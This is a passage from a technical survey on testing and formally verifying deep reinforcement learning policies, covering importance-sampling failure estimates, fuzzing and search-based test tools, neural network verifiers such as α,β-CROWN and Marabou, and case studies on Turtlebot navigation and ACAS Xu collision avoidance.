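Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimate varies least when q(x) is proportional to p(x) · √F(x). They did not know F, so they used the predictor's estimate of it. They drew a start from the ordinary distribution and kept it with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk (or a similar power). If they rejected it, they drew again. An inaccurate prediction makes this less efficient but does not bias the result, as long as the predicted risk is never zero where the agent can fail.

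For the humanoid, 15,000 episodes were enough to estimate the failure probability to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, while ordinary testing needed 510,000. For driving, the figures were 750 and 11,000. These savings, 34-fold and 14-fold, are far smaller than those for finding a single failure, because a search can stop at the easiest failure to find, while an estimate of the rate has to cover all of them.

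A better estimate also helps in choosing between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent saved during training. After 500,000 episodes of ordinary testing, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so those 36 could not be ranked. Using the predictor, they selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by ordinary testing. Reliability had also gone up and down during training, so picking the last version would not have been safe.

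### When the predictor overlooks a failing region

In the example, half of the episodes began from starts that seemed easy, which protects the tester against a bad predictor. Suppose that another 0.1% of starts, which the predictor marks as safe, lead to failure 10% of the time. They double the true failure probability to 2 in 10,000, but a tester who trusts the predictor and never samples them will still get an estimate of about 1 in 10,000. Running more episodes makes this estimate more precise without correcting it, and the results don't show the error.

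If the tester keeps sampling the overlooked starts in proportion to the other easy starts, the estimate is unbiased again. However, only about five of the 10,000 episodes will begin from them, and there is a 60% chance that none of the five fails, which leaves the estimate at about 1 in 10,000, as before. If one does fail, its weight of 1.98 raises the estimate to about 3 in 10,000. So an unbiased estimate can be too low more often than not.

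Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, draw a share α of the starting states from the region where they expect failures and the rest from the ordinary distribution p. Every region that p covers can therefore still be sampled. The resulting sampling density q(x) is at least (1 − α) · p(x), so no weight p(x)/q(x) can exceed 1 / (1 − α). *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies the same kind of mixture to rare errors of language models.

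A tester who wants an upper bound also needs a new formula, because the Clopper–Pearson method works only for results that are 0 or 1. Dietrich and colleagues prove that, with confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

Z + √(2V · ln(2/β) / N) + 7W · ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)),

where Z is the average weighted result, V is the sample variance of the weighted results, W is the largest possible weight and N is the number of episodes. On their benchmark, in which a car has to brake behind another, this bound approached the true failure probability faster than the ordinary one did.

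The weighted bound can be much worse when failures are very rare. In the original example, where only the hard starts lead to failure, its three terms at 95% confidence are about 0.0001, 0.00004 and 0.0017. Their sum is about 0.0018, while an ordinary test with one failure in 10,000 episodes gives a bound of 0.0005. The last term shrinks quickly as N grows, but in this example the weighted bound becomes the better one only after more than a million episodes, although importance sampling improves the estimate with far fewer.

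Uesato and colleagues suggest running an ordinary test in parallel and using its result if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing. They also point out that a predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates the risk, which is safer than underestimating it.

Engineers now also use predicted risk to choose training data. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) collected extra episodes in risky scenarios to improve walking and object-handling robots in simulation, and cut the robots' failure rates by 59–67%. They weighted the data to bring the mix of scenarios back towards the ordinary one. As they note, weighting cannot restore a scenario that they never collected.

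### Other ways to choose the tests

The tester may not have the training records that a failure predictor needs. Fuzzing, a common method of testing software, doesn't require them. It makes small random changes to earlier inputs. Pang and colleagues adapted it to agents in 2022 with a tool called MDPFuzz. The tester only has to set the starting situation, run the agent, and observe its states and rewards. The tool most often alters starts where a small change has a large effect on the total reward. It keeps an altered start for further changes if the agent earned less from it, or if the agent's sequence of states differed enough from those in earlier tests, as measured by a statistical model of all the states seen so far.

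*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most promising candidates. In its tool, STARLA, each candidate is an entire episode. The tool cuts two episodes at states where the agent's estimates of future return are almost the same, then joins the beginning of one to the end of the other. It also slightly changes individual states and runs the agent from there. It selects episodes for low reward, a high predicted risk of failure, and actions the agent was nearly undecided about. The tester needs episodes from training and the network's estimate for every possible action, and a vendor may refuse to supply these.

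A person's knowledge of the task can replace most of this information. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) propose prior random testing, in which the tester first says where the task should be hardest. For a landing spacecraft, that might be where the initial push is strongest. The program then spreads its tests evenly over all possible starting conditions but gives priority to the hard ones. It uses no rewards or training records and does not learn from the results of earlier tests.

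Researchers have also tried to get more out of the training records. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) builds on INDAGO, a tool that trains a failure predictor on recorded starts and outcomes and then searches for starts with a high predicted risk. It adds a second aim, which is to make the tests differ from each other. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, also use the observations, actions and rewards from every step of training. With these they train a world model, a network that predicts how an episode will continue, including what the agent will do. From a new start, their tool generates several imagined episodes and gives each one the score

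Σ Pr(the episode ends at step t) · Pr(it has failed, if it ends there),

summed over the steps. It averages these scores, and the tester runs only the most suspicious starts in the real simulator.

Imagining the episode helps most when the outcome depends on a long series of decisions. For a self-driving model car, removing this step cut the accuracy of the predictions from 0.39 to 0.18, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For a humanoid, removing it hardly changed the accuracy, probably because the humanoid's initial pose and speed largely determine whether it will fall.

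### Do these tools beat random testing?

STARLA found more failures than random testing, but on agents that failed often. On Cart-Pole, where a cart has to balance a pole, it found an average of 2,367 failing episodes with a budget of 5,441 episodes, while random testing found 1,789. On a version of Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill, it found 466 against 390 with a budget of 2,948. Random testing therefore produced failures in about 33% of Cart-Pole episodes and 13% of Mountain Car episodes, and failures that common can be found without a special search. These budgets also left out the random episodes that STARLA started from. When Zolfagharian and colleagues included them, STARLA's advantage fell from 32% to 25% on Cart-Pole and from 19% to 11% on Mountain Car.

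Some of the failures STARLA found are also open to question. When the researchers replayed a spliced episode and the agent chose an action other than the recorded one, they replaced the agent's observation with the state from the spliced episode. If the agent then chose the recorded action, they let the episode continue. They argue that the two states were usually very similar and that real sensors are imperfect. Still, a failure that depends on such a replacement might not happen when the agent runs undisturbed.

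MDPFuzz did poorly when other researchers checked it. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) found serious mistakes in the original code. In one task, the program stored the final state of each episode instead of the initial state, so later tests began where earlier ones had ended. They rewrote the tool from its published description and compared it with a simpler version that ignores whether states are new. On seven tasks, with 5,000 tests each, the simpler version always found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz. It found 175% more on an aircraft collision-avoidance task and 33% more in a driving simulator. In most tasks, MDPFuzz spent more time measuring how new states were than running the agent.

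Both versions beat random testing on six of the seven tasks. On the seventh, Lunar Lander, neither did better than random testing, even though the failures were clustered, which should have suited a method that makes small changes to promising starts. The agent failed in only about 0.5% of cases there, the lowest rate of the seven.

Lin and colleagues focused on reliable agents, all of which failed in fewer than 0.5% of random tests. The methods they compared included MDPFuzz, Mazouni and colleagues' search for diverse failures, which keeps the lowest-scoring test for each kind of behaviour, and a generative model that produces new tests. They counted how many tests each method ran before finding its first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions.

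| | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in 100,000 random tests | 226 | 164 | 56 | 112 |
| **Average tests to first failure** | | | | |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| Prior random testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| Search for diverse failures | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| Generative model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

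On Cart Pole, every tool except prior random testing was slower than random testing. All successful episodes there earn the same reward, so falling rewards can't guide a search towards failures. On Mountain Car, where low-reward starts surround the failing ones, MDPFuzz needed 96 tests, plus 2,000 that the researchers ran beforehand to give it initial examples. Counting both, it needed about as many tests as random testing.

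Small differences in the table mean little. At a failure rate of 112 in 100,000, random testing of the humanoid should take 893 tests on average to find a failure, but the measured average was 1,261. The number of tests needed to find a rare failure varies so much that even an average over 20 searches has a standard error of about 22%.

The advantage of prior random testing is too large to be luck, but it depends on the person's guess. Lin and colleagues chose the tasks and made the guesses themselves. On Mountain Car, they guessed that the hardest starts were in the middle of the range, but the failures were some way to one side. A guess will be less useful for an agent that fails in situations people consider easy. Eniser and colleagues have shown that such failures exist, which is a good reason to spread some of the tests evenly.

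Xu and colleagues gave each method 50 runs in the simulator. Using ten world models together, DreamTest found an average of 14.5 new failures on the parking task, 21.5 on the humanoid task and 12.2 on the model car task. The best competing predictors found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8. Random testing found fewer than one on the parking and model car tasks and at most four on the humanoid task. DreamTest's gains over the other predictors were statistically significant on the parking and model car tasks, but not on the humanoid task (p = 0.10).

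These results come from the best search procedure for each task, which varied. One procedure ranks 3,000 random starts and runs those with the highest scores. Another, hill climbing, takes a start that failed during training and alters it step by step to raise its score. With DreamTest, hill climbing found more failures than ranking on the parking task (14.5 versus 6.6) but fewer for the model car (4.7 versus 12.2). A tester with a new agent would not know in advance which procedure to use, so the advantage in practice is likely to be smaller than the best figures suggest.

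### Failures that no longer happen, and failures found twice

A training log records what earlier versions of the agent did. Before Xu and colleagues, researchers had used these logs to judge their predictors without checking whether the finished agent still failed from the same starting points. Xu and colleagues reran 4,547 of the recorded parking situations with the final agent. It passed 71 situations logged as failures, roughly 60% of the recorded failures, and failed 20 logged as passes. The failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%.

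Old records can also make an agent look better than it is. For the model car, 227 recorded failures became passes but 291 recorded passes became failures, so the failure rate rose from 11.5% to 12.8%. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the researchers ran each situation only once. A tester should rerun the recorded passes as well as the failures, because rerunning only the failures can lower the apparent failure rate but never raise it.

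DreamTest still had the highest average accuracy on the new results, but no predictor was very accurate. On the parking task, DreamTest scored 0.12 on the same scale, compared with 0.06 for the best competing predictor and about 0.014 for ranking the situations at random. Even a weak predictor can save a lot of testing when most situations are safe, but a low predicted risk is not good evidence that a particular situation is safe.

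A tool that starts from recorded failures can also find the same ones again. When Xu and colleagues combined DreamTest with a genetic algorithm for the model car, an average of 36.8 of its 50 tests failed, but 33 of those were exact copies of starts already in the log. The remaining 3.8 were nearly all the same kind of crash. The ranking procedure found 12.2 new failures, which fell into about five groups of similar behaviour.

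Mazouni and colleagues argue that testing should aim for variety. An engineer learns little more from fifty nearly identical crashes than from one, while five different crashes may have five different causes. How varied the failures appear depends on how the tester defines a difference. Xu and colleagues count a start as new if any of its numbers differs from a recorded failure after rounding to four decimal places, so a tiny change can be enough. They therefore also group the failures by behaviour, and they repeat this with 2 to 40 groups so that the comparison does not depend on a single choice of group count.

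### Why an empty search proves little and a long list is not a rate

On Mountain Car, the generative model in Lin and colleagues' comparison ran 100,000 tests on an agent and found no failure in 19 of its 20 repetitions. The same agent had failed 56 times in 100,000 random tests. The model had concentrated its tests in parts of the range where this agent does not fail, so the 100,000 passes provided no information about the rest of the range.

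When an ordinary test finds no failures, the tester can still put an upper bound on the failure probability, because every situation had its usual chance of being selected. When a search finds no failures, the tester can set such a bound only by knowing how likely the search was to choose each start and weighting the results accordingly. Hill climbing and genetic algorithms do not normally provide these probabilities, since each test depends on the results or scores of earlier ones. Using several different tools makes it less likely that all of them miss the same region, but the remaining probability is still unknown.

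The number of failures found also doesn't show how often the agent fails. DreamTest found 14.5 new failures in 50 parking tests, or 29%, but the agent failed in only 1.4% of the recorded situations that the researchers reran. A better search tool would raise the 29% without any change in the agent. If the researchers retrained the agent and the tool then found fewer failures, the new agent might be safer, or its failures might be in places the tool doesn't search.

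How much a search can establish therefore depends on the specification. If the specification forbids all collisions, one confirmed collision shows that the robot violates it, whether or not a better policy could have avoided that collision. If the specification allows one collision in 1,000 drives, the tester still has to measure the collision rate, however many collisions the search has found.

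## Proving that an agent never picks a forbidden action in a given range of inputs

A search can try millions of sensor readings and still miss one that makes a robot crash, because even a narrow range contains infinitely many. A verifier instead works through the network's arithmetic for the whole range at once. This requires the network's weights, so a buyer who can only send observations to a policy needs the vendor's help to run a verifier.

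A single-decision specification, as described earlier, names a set X of inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs. The policy network f violates it if

f(x) ∈ Y for some x in X.

X can be a small region around a single reading, such as every set of distances within two centimetres of the measured ones. Marzari and colleagues describe using such a region as the usual way to allow for sensor noise.

When a verifier finishes, it returns either a counterexample or the verdict that none exists. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. The verdict is harder to check because it covers infinitely many inputs.

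### Interval bounds, worked out by hand

A toy network with two inputs is enough to show the method. Let d be the distance to an obstacle ahead and s the clearance at the side, both in metres. The network computes a score for each of two actions:

turn = ReLU(s + d)

forward = 3 · ReLU(d) − 0.15

The Turtlebot's hidden units apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The robot takes whichever action scores higher, forward or turn. X contains all readings with d between 0.1 and 0.3 and s between 0.6 and 0.8. Y contains all outputs in which forward scores at least as high as turn.

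The simplest kind of verifier works out the lowest and highest value that each quantity can take, layer by layer. Here s + d lies between 0.7 and 1.1, and ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so turn has the same range. Forward lies between 3 × 0.1 − 0.15 = 0.15 and 3 × 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.75. These ranges overlap. The bounds allow forward to score 0.75 while turn scores 0.7, so the verifier can't decide.

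In fact this cannot happen, because forward reaches 0.75 only when d is 0.3, and turn falls to 0.7 only when d is 0.1. The intervals don't record that both scores depend on the same d, a weakness that Landers and Doryab point out. The result is an over-approximation, a set that contains every output the network can produce for inputs in X, plus some that it cannot. If this set contains no forbidden output, the property is proved. If all of it is forbidden, every input in X violates the property. Otherwise the property is still undecided. The method is sound, meaning that it never declares a false property proved, but incomplete, meaning that it may fail to decide.

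### Splitting the range

Cutting X in two at d = 0.2 settles the question.

| Range of d | Turn | Forward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.15 to 0.45 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.8 to 1.1 | 0.45 to 0.75 |

In each half, the lowest possible score for turn is above the highest possible score for forward, so the robot turns for every reading in X.

Branch-and-bound automates the proof. The program computes bounds on the network's outputs for a region of inputs. If the bounds prove that the agent never picks the forbidden action there, the program sets the region aside. Otherwise, it splits the region and repeats the calculation on each part. It stops when it has set aside every part or found an input for which the agent picks the forbidden action.

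The number of parts can grow quickly. Dividing the range of each of the Turtlebot's nine inputs into four gives 262,144 parts. Verifiers can instead split on a ReLU unit, treating negative and positive inputs to the unit as separate cases. The unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, so the arithmetic in each case is simpler.

### Tighter bounds from linear relaxation

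Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. Instead of storing two numbers for each quantity, a verifier can store a formula in terms of the inputs. In the toy network every ReLU has a positive input, so turn is s + d and forward is 3d − 0.15. Subtracting one from the other gives

turn − forward = s − 2d + 0.15 ≥ 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.15.

This proves the property without any splitting, and also shows that turn always wins by at least 0.15.

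The formula is exact only because no ReLU here can receive a negative input. If a unit's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the verifier encloses the unit's output between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. For z between −1 and 3, the upper line is 0.75z + 0.75. At z = 0 it allows an output of 0.75, although the true output is 0. Errors like this accumulate through the layers, and splitting the unit at zero removes them.

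The best-known verifier of this kind is α,β-CROWN. Its developers describe it in the report on a competition for such tools, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). The program adjusts the α values step by step to tighten the bounds as far as it can. The β refers to a second method, which calculates new bounds using the splits already made. The program does much of this work in parallel on a graphics processor.

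### Solving for a failing input

A constraint solver treats the network as a list of equations and inequalities and looks for an input that satisfies them all. In the toy example, a failing reading would need d between 0.1 and 0.3, s between 0.6 and 0.8, and a forward score at least as high as the turn score. Each ReLU has two cases, but d and s are positive, which leaves only the case where both units pass their inputs through. Forward then scores at least as high as turn only if

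3d − 0.15 ≥ s + d, or 2d ≥ s + 0.15.

Since s is at least 0.6, d would have to be at least 0.375, but X allows at most 0.3. No failing reading exists.

If the designer extends X to distances of up to 0.5 metres, the solver finds a counterexample. At d = 0.4 and s = 0.6, forward scores 1.05 and turn scores 1.0.

Reluplex, a solver from 2017, applied this approach to networks by extending the simplex algorithm, a standard method for systems of linear inequalities. It delayed splitting each ReLU into its two cases for as long as possible. Its successor, Marabou, also computes bounds, which can rule out many cases early. Marabou is complete as well as sound, so it always reaches an answer given enough time and memory. The two approaches now overlap, since α,β-CROWN also uses a constraint solver for some smaller networks.

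### Why some problems take so long

If k units could be on either side of zero, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of cases. The Turtlebot's network has 32 hidden units, which gives up to about 4.3 billion combinations. Good bounds usually rule out nearly all of them, but no known method does so for every network.

Computer scientists have proved that the problem is NP-hard. This means that a verifier that was fast on every network could also quickly solve a large family of problems for which no fast method is known. One of these is 3-SAT, in which the solver must choose true or false for each variable so as to satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". A network can represent this problem. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit

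ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

outputs 1 if the choice breaks the clause and 0 if it satisfies it. Further units detect inputs other than 0 and 1. If Y contains the outputs that signal a satisfied list, a "failing" input exists exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester contributed 100 networks of this type to the competition. Only half of the problems they encode have a solution. Because the correct answers are known in advance, these networks also reveal mistakes in the verifiers.

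NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how long a particular policy will take.

### What current verifiers can handle

Thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition, whose main track had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. α,β-CROWN solved the most, 3,164 (94%). It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

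The verification problems closest to checking a trained policy involve ACAS Xu, a set of 45 neural networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 hidden units. Researchers' first attempts to verify them took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The property being checked held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

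Much of this success depends on splitting regions. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, searches for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxation, but never splits a region. It solved only 92 of the 186 problems.

Large image classifiers are much harder to verify. On a set of 60 problems chosen to include many that α,β-CROWN had solved slowly or not at all, the same program solved 38. These networks have thousands of inputs, while many control policies have only a few. Marzari and colleagues compared tools on simple reinforcement learning tasks and found that those based on bounds handled growing numbers of problems better than exact solvers did.

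### Can a verifier be wrong?

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer in the main track that the organisers counted as incorrect, which includes missing counterexamples. Agate had 955 such answers, and its developer reported a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58 and α,β-CROWN had one. A false proof is the more dangerous kind of error. The organisers can detect one only if another tool produces a valid counterexample or they already know the answer.

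Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a computer running the network rounds its results. If two actions have almost equal scores, rounding can change which one the agent picks. Ladner and colleagues therefore rerun every counterexample in one fixed version of standard software, but they acknowledge that borderline cases could still give different results on other systems. An engineer can reduce this risk by requiring the permitted action to outscore the forbidden one by a small margin.

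A verifier can also supply evidence for its verdict. In the toy example, the limit d ≤ 0.3 means that 2d is at most 0.6, while a failure would require 2d to be at least 0.75. Anyone can check this contradiction without knowing how the solver found it. By Farkas' lemma, every system of linear inequalities without a solution has a similarly simple proof. Marabou can record such proofs, and Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built a separate program to check them. Few tools produce proofs so far, and the competition's organisers describe requiring them as a long-term goal.

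### Checking controllers for computer systems

In *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (2019), Kazak, Barrett and colleagues presented what they believed was the first use of formal verification on deep reinforcement learning. Their tool, Verily, uses Marabou to check three existing controllers. DeepRM schedules jobs on shared computers, Pensieve chooses the picture quality of streamed video, and Custard sets the rate at which a computer sends data over the internet. The properties they checked describe situations where the right decision seems obvious.

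| Controller | Situation | Required behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRM | Half the resources free, five small jobs waiting | Start one | Violated |
| DeepRM | All resources free, one large job waiting | Start it | Held |
| DeepRM | No resources free, five small jobs waiting | Wait | Violated |
| DeepRM | No resources free, five large jobs waiting | Wait | Violated |
| Pensieve | Fast downloads, plenty of video stored | Choose high quality | Violated |
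| Pensieve | Slow downloads, little video stored | Choose low quality | Violated |
| Custard | Steady rate below the connection's capacity | Don't stay there forever | Held |

The DeepRM checks took a few seconds each on a laptop. They also revealed a fault in the input format, which the designers chose because it makes the data easy to display. The format can represent a half-busy processor in many different ways, and the network's decision sometimes depended on which one it received.

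Pensieve was harder to check because some combinations of its inputs are impossible. Download speed multiplied by download time must equal the size of the piece of video, and Marabou could not express the product of two unknowns. Kazak and colleagues therefore fixed the download times and allowed only realistic speeds to go with them. They repeated this for 160 sets of download times per property, which took about 100 minutes. In 55 of the counterexamples for fast connections, Pensieve chose the lowest quality.

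For Custard, the solver searched for a state in which the controller would leave its rate unchanged and then observe exactly the same state again. No such state existed, so the controller cannot get stuck in that particular way. But the original network used a smooth activation function that Marabou did not support, so the researchers had to train a similar network with ReLU units. The proof applies only to that replacement. Several current verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, support smooth activation functions directly.

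Kazak and colleagues also advise caution about the violations, because some of these systems have hand-written rules that can override the network and stop a bad decision from taking effect.

### Filtering 780 navigation policies

Amir and colleagues used Marabou to choose between their Turtlebot policies. For an obstacle straight ahead, X contains every input in which the front sensor measures between 13.5 and 18.5 centimetres and the other six measure at least 20. The target can be in any direction but not right next to the robot. The sensors measure from the robot's centre, so an obstacle 13.5 centimetres away is already touching the robot. A policy that chooses "forward" on any of these inputs will hit the obstacle within two steps.

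Of the 780 policies, 699 violated this property. With the obstacle slightly to the left, 710 failed, and with it slightly to the right, 717 did. Most of these checks took seconds.

The researchers also looked for endless turning, which requires a query that covers more than one decision. They kept these queries manageable by spacing the laser beams at the same angle as the robot's turns. After a 30-degree turn to the right, six of the seven beams point where their neighbours pointed before, so their distances are already known. A query with two copies of the network can then check whether the robot would turn right, turn left and be back where it started. The researchers found 619 policies that could do this forever. A full circle takes 12 turns, so checking for one requires 12 copies of the network. Those queries usually ran for hours, and about 29% of them reached the 12-hour limit without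 an answer.

Only two policies passed all six checks. The researchers also ran policies on a physical Turtlebot and confirmed that the ones their method had rejected behaved badly.

The three training algorithms produce scores on different scales, so to compare them fairly, Amir and colleagues counted a collision violation only if "forward" won by a certain margin. For PPO the margin was 4.821, which is larger than the winning margin in three quarters of the decisions they sampled. But the robot moves forward when that action wins by any amount, so a PPO policy that passed could still drive into an obstacle, as long as "forward" never won by more than 4.821. Both surviving policies came from PPO, so an engineer who wanted to rely on either should repeat the check with a margin of zero, or a tiny one to allow for rounding. The violations they found still stand, because each comes with a concrete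 reading on which "forward" wins clearly.

### Would a cheaper search have been enough?

Amir and colleagues also tried a gradient attack, which starts from one input and repeatedly changes it in the direction that most raises the score of the forbidden action. The attack found 1,421 (67%) of the 2,126 collision violations that Marabou had found. The share was 88% for policies trained with Reinforce, 58% for PPO and 53% for DDQN.

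This attack was fairly weak, with one starting point per query and 40 steps. More starting points would probably have found more violations. But failed attempts can't prove that no violation exists, so a gradient attack is most useful as a quick first step. Several tools in the competition try to find a counterexample before they attempt a proof.

### Which readings determined an action?

A verifier can also help explain a decision. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) defines an explanation as a set of inputs whose actual values guarantee the chosen action, whatever the other inputs are.

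In the toy network, suppose the obstacle is 0.05 metres ahead and the side clearance can be anything from 0 to 1. Forward scores 0 and turn scores at least 0.05, so the robot turns whatever the clearance is, and the distance ahead is enough to explain the decision. At 0.2 metres the distance is not enough, because forward scores 0.45 and the robot would go forward if the side clearance were 0.

To find an explanation for a larger network, the program starts with all the inputs fixed and frees them one at a time. Each time, the verifier checks whether any other action has become possible. If so, the program fixes that input again. This takes nine queries to the verifier for a single Turtlebot decision. The resulting explanation contains no unnecessary inputs, but a different one might be shorter, and finding the shortest can take exponentially many queries.

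This partly answers the complaint that nobody can interpret the network. An engineer learns which readings were sufficient for a decision, with a guarantee that approximate explanation methods lack. The engineer does not learn why training made the network respond to those readings as it does.

### Where a policy fails, and how much

A single counterexample does not show whether a policy fails at one odd reading or across half of X. Repeating a query with different limits can reveal more. Amir and colleagues did this to find the obstacle distance below which a policy would not move forward under any of the readings they considered. They repeatedly halved the range of possible distances until they had the answer to within a centimetre. One of the two surviving policies could move forward with an obstacle slightly more than 42 centimetres ahead, while the other never did so at less than 88.

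The full answer is the set of all failing inputs:

Γ = {x in X : f(x) ∈ Y}.

For the toy network with distances of up to 0.5 metres, Γ contains the readings with 2d ≥ s + 0.15. The policy fails from d = 0.375 upwards when the side clearance is 0.6, and from d = 0.475 upwards when it is 0.8. Γ makes up about 19% of X, but the failure probability could be very different because the robot may meet some readings much more often than others.

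Computing Γ exactly is #P-hard. Problems in the class #P ask how many solutions exist, which is at least as hard as asking whether there is one. An exact method may also return a huge number of small pieces, which can fill the computer's memory and be of little use to an engineer.

Approximate methods describe most of the region with simpler shapes. PREMAP uses linear bounds to find areas where every input fails. ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe also use random samples, so their guarantees are probabilistic. If 299 randomly chosen inputs from an area all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that at least 99% of the inputs in that area fail, by the same reasoning as the zero-failure rule for test episodes.

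Marzari and colleagues compare these methods on four tasks. VCAS is a network that advises aircraft to climb or descend to avoid a collision. In Dubins rejoin, one aircraft has to join another in formation. The table shows how much of the failing region each method found and how long it took.

| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 90.8% in 12.8 s | 90.5% in 0.65 s | 90.5% in 0.3 s |
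| Cart-Pole | 75.5% in 32 s | 76.5% in 2 s | 76.8% in 4.5 s |
| Lunar Lander | 75.1% in 85 s | 76.5% in 12 s | 75.6% in 59 s |
| Dubins rejoin | 78.7% in 656 s | 85.0% in 260 s | 90.1% in 66 s |

The exact method took 6,352 seconds on VCAS. RF-ProVe was roughly 21,000 times as fast, but missed almost a tenth of the failing region. The two sampling methods also had errors of at most 0.5%, while PREMAP had none.

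An engineer who wants to know where to collect more training data can use a map that misses a tenth of the failing inputs. For a shield that blocks the policy in dangerous situations, the missing inputs could be the ones where the robot crashes. The shield therefore needs an outer bound, which contains every failing input and some harmless ones.

### One decision, and inputs that may never occur

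Apart from the checks for endless turning, each of these proofs concerns a single decision. A policy that never drives into an obstacle close ahead can still steer into a corner where every action leads to a collision. Ruling that out requires a proof about whole runs.

A proof also applies only to the network that the verifier examined. Amir and colleagues checked for full-circle turning in policies from different stages of each training run. In 21 cases with DDQN, 10 with Reinforce and one with PPO, a policy had the desired property but a later version from the same run did not. Further training can therefore remove a desired property even when the success rate stays high.

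If X is too narrow, a proof doesn't cover some situations that the robot will meet. If X is too broad, the verifier may report a failure on an input that can never occur, as it could have done with Pensieve's impossible combinations of speed and time. Policies with memory make X harder to choose, because part of their input is an internal state left over from earlier observations. Marzari and colleagues point out that current methods usually can't determine which internal states a real history could produce, so they may return counterexamples that no run of the agent would reach.

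For a policy that uses a camera, nobody can write down the set of all images that show an obstacle ahead. One of the competition's benchmarks avoids this problem for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. It reuses a combined network from an earlier paper, in which an image generator feeds the controller. The generator produces the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent other variation in the scene. X then has only four dimensions, and several tools solved all 60 problems. The proofs cover every image that the generator can produce from the input ranges checked, but a real camera may record something that the generator would never produce, such as an unusual shadow or a vehicle on the taxiway.

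## Proving properties of whole runs

A policy that is almost always right at each step can still go wrong in most of its runs. If it picks a wrong action in one step out of 1,000, and errors at different steps are independent, the chance of at least one error in a run of 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63.

A run can fail even when every decision passes its check. Suppose a specification lets a drone drift by up to 5 centimetres per second. A drone that drifts 2 centimetres to the left every second never violates it, but after a minute it is 1.2 metres off course and may have hit a wall. Marzari and colleagues cite this build-up of small errors as a reason that checking single steps cannot establish safety over a long run.

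### Collisions that single-decision checks cannot rule out

Researchers have spent years checking the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks one decision at a time. A typical property is that a network advises a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Even if this holds, the turn may come too late, or the advice may change a second later. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole flights. The networks are compressed copies of a large table of advice and were not trained by deep reinforcement learning, but they act in a closed loop, as deep reinforcement learning agents do.

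Bak and Tran assumed easy conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed all advice instantly, and an intruder (the other aircraft) that flew straight at a constant speed. They defined a collision as coming within 500 feet of the intruder at the same altitude.

They worked backwards from the collisions. They divided all possible collision states into about 1.27 million groups and calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. They kept an earlier state only if the network would have given the advice that led from it to the collision. They repeated the calculation, second by second, until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were so far apart that the system had not yet switched on. To avoid analysing the networks' arithmetic, they rounded each state to the centre of a small cell before giving it to the network, so one run of the network determined the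 advice for the whole cell.

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed such cases without the rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the angle to the intruder had passed from −180 to +180 degrees. Both angles represent the same direction, but the network receives them as very different numbers. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

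Random simulation could easily have missed these failures. When the aircraft's relative altitude was changing, tests of 1.5 million random encounters each found an average of 0.07 collisions, so more than nine out of ten such tests would have found none.

Bak and Tran proved that no collision was possible at the one-second checks when the protected aircraft flew only at high speeds, from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes. It applies to the networks with rounding, so an operator who wants the guarantee has to install the rounding too.

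### Pushing a set of states forward

Reachability analysis more often starts from the beginning of a run. Let X₀ be the set of starting states, and let f be one step of the closed loop, in which the policy picks an action and the environment responds. The sets of states that the system can reach are

R₀ = X₀, and Rₜ₊₁ = f(Rₜ).

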